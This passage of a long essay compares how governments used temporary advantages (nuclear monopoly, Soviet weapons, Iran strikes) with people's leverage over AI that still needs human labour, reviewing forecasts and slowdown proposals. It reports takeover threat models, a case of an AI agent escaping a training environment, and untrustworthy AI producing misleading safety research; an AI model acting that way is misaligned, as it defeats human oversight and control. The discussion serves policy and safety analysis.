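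Sceptics doubt Russia could have used much more money well. The Marshall Plan had supported working market economies, while Russia was still creating property law, banks and a tax system. In July 1998 the International Monetary Fund and others arranged a package of more than $20 billion, and Russia defaulted the following month. But that package came when investors were already fleeing, so its failure does not show what aid could have done in early 1992. Sachs has a good case that the United States should have taken the risk, since a few billion dollars was small compared with its defence budget. There is much less evidence that the money would have kept Russia democratic.

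### The Budapest Memorandum

On 5 December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek action by the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. They signed similar documents with Kazakhstan and Belarus. American officials called the promises assurances, not guarantees, because they did not want to commit the United States to defend Ukraine. Russia broke its promises to Ukraine when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched its full invasion in 2022.

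Many Ukrainians now think that their country gave up a nuclear deterrent in exchange for a worthless document. Ukraine had factories that built long-range missiles and engineers who understood them, so it might eventually have gained independent control of some weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that only a nuclear deterrent could reliably protect Ukraine from Russia.

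In 1994, however, Moscow still controlled the launch codes, and the warheads needed regular servicing in Russia. Vitaly Kataev, a Russian arms official, wrote in September that a warhead's permitted life was 12 years and that some in Ukraine were close to the limit. He expected Ukraine to end up paying Russia to take them away. Kataev had an interest in making Ukraine's position look hopeless, but building replacements would certainly have been slow and expensive. Ukraine would also have faced Russian threats without Western aid for years before it had a usable force.

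The United States therefore deserves less criticism for persuading Ukraine to disarm than for offering so little in return. A treaty obliging it to defend Ukraine would have needed 67 votes in the Senate and probably would not have got them. The United States could more easily have promised to arm Ukraine and sanction Russia if Russia attacked. Nobody can say whether that promise would have deterred Russia in 2014, but it would have given Ukraine a stronger claim to help.

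### What survived in 2026

Russia let its main threat reduction agreement with the United States expire in June 2013. A narrower agreement replaced it, but at the end of 2014 Russia stopped most joint work on securing nuclear material on its territory. Russia had become richer and no longer wanted foreigners at its military sites. The threat reduction programme shifted its work to other countries. In 2014 its specialists destroyed about 600 tonnes of Syrian chemicals aboard an American ship, and by 2016 it was working in more than 40 countries.

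It is still producing results in Kazakhstan. According to The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire*, the United States and Kazakhstan have removed or diluted another 210 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since 1994. In 2017 the International Atomic Energy Agency opened a reserve of low-enriched fuel at Mette's old plant, so that countries can get fuel without building their own enrichment plants. According to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, Kazakhstan has offered to store Iran's enriched uranium there as part of a peace deal between Iran and the United States.

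Belarus is no longer free of nuclear weapons. In June 2023 President Vladimir Putin said that the first Russian short-range warheads had arrived there, which partly reversed the withdrawals of 1991 and 1992. The warheads remain under Russian control. Ukraine and Kazakhstan have no nuclear weapons.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, though Russia had stopped allowing inspections and sharing data before it expired. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) charts the decline of both arsenals from separate peaks of more than 30,000 American and about 40,000 Soviet warheads to fewer than 6,000 each, including retired ones. Both can put stored warheads back on missiles within months or a few years. Russia cannot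 recover the 500 tonnes of uranium it sold, because American reactors have used most of it, but by Mikhailov's figure it may have kept as much as 700 tonnes.

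## Why governments use or waste temporary advantages

Political scientists who study temporary advantages have mostly asked when a government will fight before it loses one. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American atomic monopoly, or China before its first nuclear test in 1964. In 2025 and 2026 it joined Israel in attacking Iran. Theories of preventive war help explain these choices, but they are less useful for explaining why so many governments neither fight nor use their advantage in any other way.

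### Do states jump through windows?

In *Causes of War*, Van Evera describes several dangers of shifting power besides preventive war. A declining state may take more risks in diplomacy, because a war now looks better than the same war later. In 1953 an American presidential study group warned that "time has been working against us" and recommended a more aggressive policy, while admitting it carried "a substantial risk of general war". Declining states also rush negotiations. In 1755 Britain and France were close to settling a dispute over the Ohio Valley when both hurried into military action.

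A rising state has the opposite incentive, since it gains by keeping the peace until it is stronger. Van Evera explains that this does not cancel out the danger, because other states doubt that the rising state will keep its promises once it is stronger, and it has reason to hide its grievances in the meantime. Hitler spoke of peace in 1933, when Germany was weak, which helped persuade Britain and France to delay rearming.

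Van Evera counts nine major wars since 1756 to which windows, or false beliefs about them, arguably contributed. In September 1941 the head of Japan's naval staff argued for war with the United States by saying, "we are getting weaker. By contrast, the enemy is getting stronger." The false alarms about Soviet bombers and missiles also involved imagined windows, but they led to an arms build-up rather than war.

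Dale Copeland's more unified theory is that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power fears a steep decline. He thinks this fear is more dangerous when there are only two great powers, for reasons Levy summarises in *Preventive War*. When there are several, a declining state can look for allies, and it has to worry that a third power will take advantage if war weakens it. On this reasoning, the late 1940s should have been very dangerous, because the United States had one rival and no third power to fear.

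Richard Ned Lebow asked in *Windows of opportunity* (1984) whether states exploit temporary advantages. Germany's behavior before the First World War is hard to explain if they do. In 1905 Japan had just defeated Russia, which also faced revolution at home, and France could not have resisted Germany alone. According to History News Network, some Germans wanted to attack, but Britain supported France and German leaders feared that the public would not back a war over Morocco. Germany went to war nine years later, when its chances were worse. Van Evera could reply that its leaders were more pessimistic by then and so had more to fear from waiting. Even so, the size of the opportunity was a poor predictor of when Germany would fight.

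Lebow later compiled data on wars since 1648 and concluded in *The Past and Future of War* that rising and dominant powers fight for standing far more often than for security, and that the evidence gives "no support" to theories based on power transitions. Some of his disagreement with Van Evera must come from the fact that motives are hard to classify, since German leaders in 1914 could have wanted both standing and security. Levy knows of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself. Many power shifts also happen without a war. Britain did not fight to stop the United States from overtaking it, and according to Military Strategy Magazine, declining states have usually bought more weapons and trained more soldiers instead of fighting.

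### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that they may still fail to reach one because of a commitment problem, in which the side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep to the bargain later. This can happen even when the two sides agree completely about who is stronger and understand each other's aims. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect the other side to attack it.

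*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of failure, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Two sides divide one unit of benefit every year, and each values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's. If they fight, each side loses 1 unit of benefit in the fighting, and the winner takes the whole unit every year from then on. The declining side has a 0.9 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.5 from next year on.

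1. One unit a year for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 today.
2. If they fight now, the declining side can expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and the rising side 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0.
3. Next year the rising side could expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from a war. It will not accept less than 4 from then on, which leaves at most 10 − 4 = 6 for the declining side.
4. That 6 is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 today. If the rising side also gives up everything this year, the declining side gets at most 1 + 5.4 = 6.4.

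The declining side attacks because war is worth 8 to it and peace at most 6.4. Both sides would do better if the declining side received 0.85 units every year forever, which would be worth 8.5 to it and 1.5 to the rising side. But by next year the rising side could get 4 by fighting, so it would not keep a promise that left it only 1.5.

If the declining side's chance of winning now were only 0.6, war would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to it. Peace would then be better if it gave the declining side more than 5 of the possible 6.4. In Fearon's version, the rising side sets the terms and next year offers only 4, which is what the declining side could get by fighting then. Peace is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the declining side still attacks. With these numbers, the outcome depends on who makes the offers whenever the chance of winning now is between 0.56 and 0.74.

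The speed of the decline also matters. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 over eight years. The rising side could let it have everything for those eight years and 0.6 units a year afterwards, and would never do better by fighting. This deal is worth about 8.3 to the declining side, so it has no reason to attack. If the fall took four years, the same kind of deal would be worth only about 7.4.

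An agreement can also work by limiting the shift in power. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving up some of its new strength, because this makes an attack on it less likely. In the example, an arms limit that kept the declining side's chance of winning at 0.7 would raise the most that side could get from peace to 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, which is more than war is worth to it. The Baruch Plan was also meant to limit the shift, but its order of steps created a new commitment problem.

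Bahar Leventoğlu and Branislav Slantchev argue in *The Armed Peace* (2007) that this account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The example assumes that the winner keeps everything for ever. If the winner instead keeps everything for only five years before the two sides return to equal shares, war now is worth about 5.6 to the declining side. The most it can get from peace is still 6.4, so it should not attack even though it would win nine times out of ten. A government considering a preventive attack therefore needs to know how quickly its opponent could recover.

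### Doubt about when an advantage will end

Governments seldom know exactly when power will shift, as both sides in the example do. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whose work is discussed in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance), argue that the most dangerous shifts usually result from a deliberate decision, such as starting a nuclear weapons programme. If the stronger state could reliably detect such a programme, its threat to attack would probably deter the other from starting one. When it can't, it may go to war over a programme that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003, or overlook one that does.

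The American atomic monopoly fits the second possibility, because Truman expected it to last much longer than it did and saw little reason to hurry.

Fear of losing an advantage can also make a government act sooner. Paul's *Time Pressure and War Initiation* describes President George H. W. Bush and his advisers as under intense time pressure to attack Iraq in January 1991. The British also feared losing Ultra, but this made them more careful, because using the intelligence could have ended their access to it. Trying to negotiate about the Soviet bomb did not make it arrive sooner, so Truman had no comparable reason to hold back.

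Sudden shocks often moved governments to act more than forecasts did. Bush, for example, did not withdraw short-range nuclear weapons until the attempted coup in Moscow prompted him to. Levy cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought Americans would support bold action only when they were very angry or frightened, and that a rival's new weapons were not enough. A slowly closing window seldom makes people angry or frightened.

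### Short horizons and tight budgets

Leaders who start a war have to answer for its losses, but they can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. Levy adds that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after a defeat. Brodie called gambling at unlimited stakes for a speculative long-term gain "most uncharacteristic of politicians". David Edelstein makes the related argument in *Over the Horizon* that leaders who care mainly about the next few years often cooperate with a rising state, because trade or help against another enemy is useful now and the danger is still remote.

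This helps explain why governments neglect slow projects such as improving reactors or replacing weak ciphers. But it does not always make them cautious. Levy points to evidence that people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, so a leader who expects decline may be unusually willing to gamble, as Japan's leaders were in 1941.

After a war, pressure to save money makes it harder for a government to use a military advantage. Gavin notes in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* that until 1950 the United States almost completely demobilised in peacetime. Its armed forces shrank from about 12 million in 1945 to 1.6 million in 1947. Demobilisation made a preventive war less practical, but it was a reasonable response to peace and freed workers for civilian industry. Congress still funded the Marshall Plan.

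Programmes that pay for themselves, such as Intelsat and the purchases of Russian uranium, seem easier to sustain than those that need annual appropriations, though two examples are not much evidence.

### Democratic and moral restraint

Randall Schweller has argued that democracies never fight preventive wars, especially against states of similar strength. Levy considers this "too strong" but finds it plausible that democracies are less willing to start such wars. Voters may think preventive wars are wrong, and leaders may fear a divided country if the war goes badly. Levy also cites Scott Silverstone's study of Germany's 1936 move into the demilitarised Rhineland. Britain and France held back partly because they feared that even a successful war would lack support at home and leave an unstable peace that few would consider legitimate.

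Truman objected to preventive war on military as well as moral grounds. Later American conduct suggests that moral objections made preventive attacks less likely but did not rule them out, since Kennedy's advisers considered one against China.

Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo against using nuclear weapons developed after 1945. Gavin accepts that a powerful norm exists but doubts that it amounts to a taboo. The norm can't explain much of Truman's restraint, because it was only beginning to form at the time and did not rule out attacks with conventional bombs. The norm mattered more later, when the United States had enough nuclear weapons to destroy a much weaker opponent.

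### Bureaucratic interests

Organisations tend to favour the uses of an advantage that give them more work or money. The US Air Force produced the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and NSA tried to keep cryptography difficult for outsiders. These interests explain what officials recommended better than what governments decided. For example, the Air Force did not get the preventive war or all the bombers it wanted.

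Organisations with permanent budgets can also spend decades pursuing a goal that politicians would drop. *Rethinking the Bomb* argues that the United States never permanently gave up trying to regain nuclear superiority. In the 1970s it accepted equal numbers of weapons in its treaties with the Soviet Union while investing heavily in accurate missiles, submarine tracking and intelligence. Several presidents also wanted superiority, so the armed services were not the only cause. By contrast, nobody in Washington had a comparable interest in pursuing the Baruch Plan after 1946.

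### Advantages that cannot buy what the holder wants

Some governments left an advantage unused because it did little to help with their main problem. The atomic bomb could not make Stalin trust foreign inspectors, and no Western government needed anything that Sputnik could provide.

The governments that used their advantages more successfully had something that other governments wanted. Europeans needed dollars in 1947 and satellite service in 1964. In the early 1990s Russia needed money, and Ukraine needed both money and Western support. All of them could have refused, but they would have been worse off. They also had less to fear from agreeing than Stalin did in 1946, because only Ukraine was asked to go permanently without a weapon that its main rival still had.

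Ukraine's bargain worked for the United States and Russia but not for Ukraine, which could not take its warheads back when Russia broke its promises.

### China in 1963 and 1964, Iran in 2025 and 2026

In the early 1960s the United States expected China to test an atomic bomb soon. Burr and Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, report that Kennedy's administration began a huge intelligence effort to follow China's nuclear programme. According to the National Security Archive (2001), Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing it or sending in covert paramilitary forces, and his aides discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help limit the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a joint US-Soviet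 attack in mind.

State Department analysts thought a Chinese bomb would change less than Kennedy feared. In an October 1963 study, they recognised the bomb's "direct military value" in deterring an attack on Chinese territory, according to the National Security Archive. But the United States would remain far stronger. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes their conclusion that "present policies require no change". They expected China to keep testing its neighbours with small border conflicts and supporting revolutionary movements, much as it already did. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably. The article's title overstates the study's effect, though, because there were other reasons not to attack.

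One reason not to attack China's nuclear plants was that American intelligence could not be sure it had found all the important ones. An attack might have started a war in Asia without preventing a test. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, preferring to let the test take place. They left open the possibility of bombing the plants if war with China broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

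Iran was much weaker than its opponents in 2025. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024, and Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, had suffered heavy losses. Iran had also accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites. Israel's attack was preventive, although Israel called it pre-emptive. American intelligence had reported in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, so the danger was that it might decide to build one later.

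| | China, 1963–64 | Iran, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|

| Feared change | A small Chinese force facing a much larger American one | A bomb within reach of Israel, a small country |
| Main doubt | Whether the United States had found all the plants | Whether Iran would decide to build a bomb |
| Ability to hit back | A very large army near American allies | Missiles and drones, but weakened defences and allies |
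| Decision | No attack | Attacks in June 2025 and from February 2026 |

Levy's conditions for preventive attacks fit this contrast fairly well. They include a rival about to cross an important military threshold, an expectation that it will use its new strength aggressively, and a good chance of success with little harm to the attacker. Levy notes that a rising state may threaten an ally more than the country that considers attacking it. Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 for similar reasons. The attacks on Iran are hard to reconcile with a general rule that democracies avoid preventive war. They do not refute the narrower form of Schweller's claim, because Iran was not comparable in strength to its attackers.

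After the attacks of June 2025, international inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's enriched uranium was, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran. Levy had warned that a limited strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection also applies, since winning the first war did not remove the reason to fight again. It is too early to know how long the second war has delayed an Iranian bomb.

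Restraint towards China looks wise now because China never used its bomb and opened relations with the United States in the early 1970s. Johnson could not have foreseen this, but he knew that American forces would remain much stronger than China's for years, which gave him a good reason to wait.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the advantage real? | Did the holder know when it would end? | Use made of it | What lasted |
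|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Yes, but small | No | Cautious diplomacy, no attack | More confident American promises to allies |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes, but small | No | Offer of international control | No agreement |
| Postwar institutions, 1944–51 | Yes, and broad | Only roughly | Loans, grants and alliances | The IMF, the World Bank and NATO |
| Soviet lead in space, from 1957 | Yes, but narrow | Only roughly | Propaganda | Free passage for satellites, which also helped the United States |
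| Communications satellites, from 1962 | Yes | Roughly | Founding of Intelsat | A global system that outlasted American control |
| Soviet bomber and missile leads, 1955–83 | Mostly imagined | Wrong dates | American arms build-up | Larger and more accurate arsenals |
| Ultra, 1940–45 | Yes | No | Careful use in battle | Intelligence partnership with the United States |
| Crypto AG, 1970–2018 | Yes | No | Long-term spying | Little after strong ciphers spread |
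| GCHQ's public-key methods, 1970–76 | Yes | No | Secrecy, with little known use | No known advantage |
| American controls on cryptography, 1977–2000 | Yes, but shrinking | Expected erosion, no date | Limits on research and exports | Some weak encryption and distrust of NSA |
| Undisclosed cipher weaknesses, 2026 | Yes | No | Warnings and faster replacement | Too early to judge |
| Soviet weapons, from 1991 | Yes | No | Aid, purchases and removal | Ukraine and Kazakhstan without nuclear weapons |
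| NATO enlargement, from 1999 | Yes | No | New members | A larger alliance and a dispute with Russia |
| Chinese bomb, 1963–64 | Yes | Roughly | No attack | A Chinese nuclear force |
| Iranian programme, 2025–26 | Yes | No | Two rounds of attacks | Too early to judge |

Some governments used an advantage well without knowing when it would end, and others knew but still wasted it. The United States knew roughly when China would test a bomb and let it happen, while the effort to help Russia with its weapons succeeded even though nobody knew how long Russia would accept that help. The most durable gains came from physically removing something dangerous or creating an organisation that its members wanted to keep, and threats and prestige produced much less.

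These cases are not a fair sample of temporary advantages. Most of the holders were American, and most of the episodes are famous because they were dramatic or because governments later opened their files. A secret advantage that its holder used well may still be secret. Crypto AG would have been missing from any table like this one before 2020. The rows also overlap. The atomic monopoly, the Baruch Plan and the first postwar institutions involved the same government in the same few years, so they cannot count as three independent tests.

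Gavin calls explaining why nuclear war did not happen a "methodological nightmare", and the difficulty applies equally to preventive wars that governments decided against. In 1947, democratic restraint, a shortage of bombs and doubt about Soviet progress all favoured deciding against war, and we cannot separate their effects using one case. A better test would list large shifts in power, including those that led to nothing, and examine what each government did. Levy points out that the usual statistics on soldiers, population and industry would miss many sudden shifts, such as those caused by a nuclear programme or a large arms sale. Researchers would first have to collect better data on these.

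## The period in which AI depends on people, and proposals for using it

People have an advantage over AI systems as long as those systems need human labour to keep running. This advantage differs in important ways from one state's lead over another. Several groups have proposed ways to use the time that remains, but they do not all mean the same window.

### What self-sufficient AI would need

Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, because she thought the term "artificial general intelligence" had become too vague to forecast. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

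Just to keep running, the AI systems would need robots to maintain the power supply and data centres and replace worn-out parts. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Later they would need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against solar storms and their own pollution. Much of this would require new science.

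The definition depends on how much automation people have installed as well as on what AI can do. If people still maintained the power stations by hand and then died, even a very capable AI population might soon fail. Cotra doubts that this gap between capability and automation would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would hurry to automate. She also expects a period in which people still do a few tasks and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without them.

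### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee, in a conversation with Cotra, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee has reported on robots for years and thinks they always take longer than people expect. He once visited a company whose wheeled robots delivered lunch at a university, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Humanoid robots are harder to build. They can dance, but they struggle to pick up an object without crushing it, because they lack the touch and fine control of a human hand. They also wear out, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a broken elbow motor is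 not worth buying. Even after someone builds a good prototype, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots that would be needed.

Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made 10 million by the tenth year and 100 million by the fourteenth. If each robot lasted only a week, there would not be 10 million working at once until the seventeenth year. But Lee doubts that demand would grow this way, since a simpler robot with a human helper is cheaper for most jobs.

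They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the workers' skills that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have a strong commercial reason to train AI on this knowledge, because AI developers are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips. More capable AI could also learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Lee is not sure that replacing the workers would make the factories much more productive.

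Lee's examples are good evidence about how fast companies deploy robots when people do the engineering, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI does much of that work, as Cotra expects. She also thinks very advanced AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could take decades.

### How many people AI needs

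Cotra calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and thinks weaker milestones will matter more for policy. One of these depends on how many people an AI population needs and whether they must be experts. She guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. Later, millions of robots might do most of the physical work, while a few thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces follow instructions from AI.

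Lee agrees that AI could direct workers in this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, if the workers put up with it. But he thinks this would take far more than a few thousand workers, because the jobs are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

People have leverage only if enough of them can refuse to work. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would be hard to bribe or threaten. But once AI depends on only thousands or hundreds of people, Cotra points out, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough to keep it running.

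People could also lose control much earlier. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in power while still depending on people for essential physical work. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of their subjects. She therefore opposes waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

### Three different windows

Discussions of AI strategy often conflate three advantages: one country's lead over another, one company's lead over its rivals, and people's leverage over AI. The United States loses its national lead if China catches up, and a company loses its lead if a competitor catches up, even one in the same city. People could lose their leverage over AI even if both leads held. For example, the United States could lose control of its own AI while further ahead of China than ever.

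Using one advantage can also mean giving up another. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that if AI companies published all their research, they would find it much harder to build secret loyalties into their models. But the companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Conversely, a country that races to protect its lead has less time to make AI safe.

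### Plan A and the verified slowdown

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. It presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, summarises the main steps.

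1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that both countries can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.
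4. They set a ceiling on what AI may be able to do, and raise it together.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI reaches the level of the most brilliant people. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.

Plan A would give up America's lead over China to prolong people's leverage over AI. China might agree because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946 and refused international control of atomic energy, but under Plan A both countries would open their facilities to inspection.

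The agreement would itself create a window, because arms control treaties often collapse and a country that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips might build a dangerous AI after a decade or more. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train such an AI on equipment small enough to hide. Astral Codex Ten therefore recommends that America and China get what they need from the deal within a decade or two. Unequal economic growth could also upset the balance between them. If America's economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, America's would become about nine times larger relative to China's in ten years.

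In the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, one critic argued that controls on large data centres would fail if researchers discovered and published a much more efficient algorithm. The critic wanted restrictions on sharing such research. Kokotajlo replied that these restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The plan does include measures to slow algorithmic progress.

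Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a military objection. A government that broke the agreement could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for holes in the monitoring, and the other side might have only days to destroy the violator's computers. Forethought suggests that countries keep their armed forces too far from their own data centres to defend them, but it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that.

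### Burning the lead

The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* assumes a weaker option, Plan C, with much less lead time. Without a treaty, a leader can still "burn the lead" by slowing down to work on safety until its rivals catch up. If it is six months ahead and stops completely, it has six months. If it continues at a fraction f of its rivals' speed, it has 6 / (1 − f) months, or a year at half speed. But during that year its own AI would still advance as much as its rivals' AI does in six months. The leader would also have less time if rivals stole its research.

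Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, does not expect developers to be willing to give up their whole lead very often. They have given up small parts of it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of an isolated training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

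Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks is short, but it gives staff some time to test each model before using it to build the next.

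### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to stop any country from using a lead in AI to dominate others. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would sabotage the rival's AI project. It might start with cyberattacks and, if these failed, bomb the data centres. Fear of sabotage would discourage states from making such bids.

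Deterrence needs less trust than Plan A, but each state would have to know what its rivals were doing and act in time. In 1964 American intelligence could not be sure it had found all of China's important nuclear plants, and spies watching AI projects would have similar doubts. Deterrence might give governments and companies more time, but they would still have to use it to make AI safe.

### Using AI for safety research

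AI companies hope to use AI to solve the alignment problem. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would try to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team the following year, but the idea remains central to the companies' plans and to Plan A.

The window in this case is the period when AI can do useful research but cannot escape control. Delay may be more valuable in that period than it was earlier. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who used to think slowing down was pointless but changed their mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers.

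But AI that is not yet trustworthy might produce safety research that looks good but is wrong. Under Plan A, people and other AI systems would watch it closely for years. A company with a few months' lead would have much less time to check, and would have strong commercial reasons to use the same AI to build a more capable model.

### The staff letter and the dispute over limits

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter on pacing AI development, and 1,224 had signed by the next day. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not call for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By one rough count, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 3 per cent of OpenAI's signed it. Nate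 Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter understated the danger.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A limit agreed then might have helped it stay ahead.

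In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Companies would promise not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

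Perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the progress in that time came from later training, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it. Differences in data and in how models divide up text also make companies' scores hard to compare.

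Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

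*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day, outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without people, and to pace frontier development more generally. Amodei called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted to keep export controls on China while seeking cooperation on safety. He would slow the companies somewhat but try to keep America's lead.

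On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought perplexity had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

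### What had been adopted by December 2026

| Proposal | What it would use up | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | America's lead over China | Proposed |
| Burning the lead | The leader's time advantage | Short delays by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Time before any state dominates | Proposed |
| AI labour for safety research | Time in which people can still control capable AI | In use, with no agreed share |
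| Tools for pacing AI | Little, until someone uses them | Requested by staff and endorsed by two companies |
| Shared capability limits | Some of the companies' speed | Proposed, with some figures published |

The main agreement among the companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and none of the four layers limits how capable a model may become.

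President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Outside evaluators have begun working with Anthropic inside the company. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the two countries have not agreed to slow down.

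## How leverage over dependent AI differs from a lead over another state

People have more direct power over AI systems that still need them than the United States ever had over the Soviet Union, but that power may be harder to use. The bargaining arguments below apply only to AI, conscious or not, that pursues its own goals and plans around what people will do.

### People make the other party

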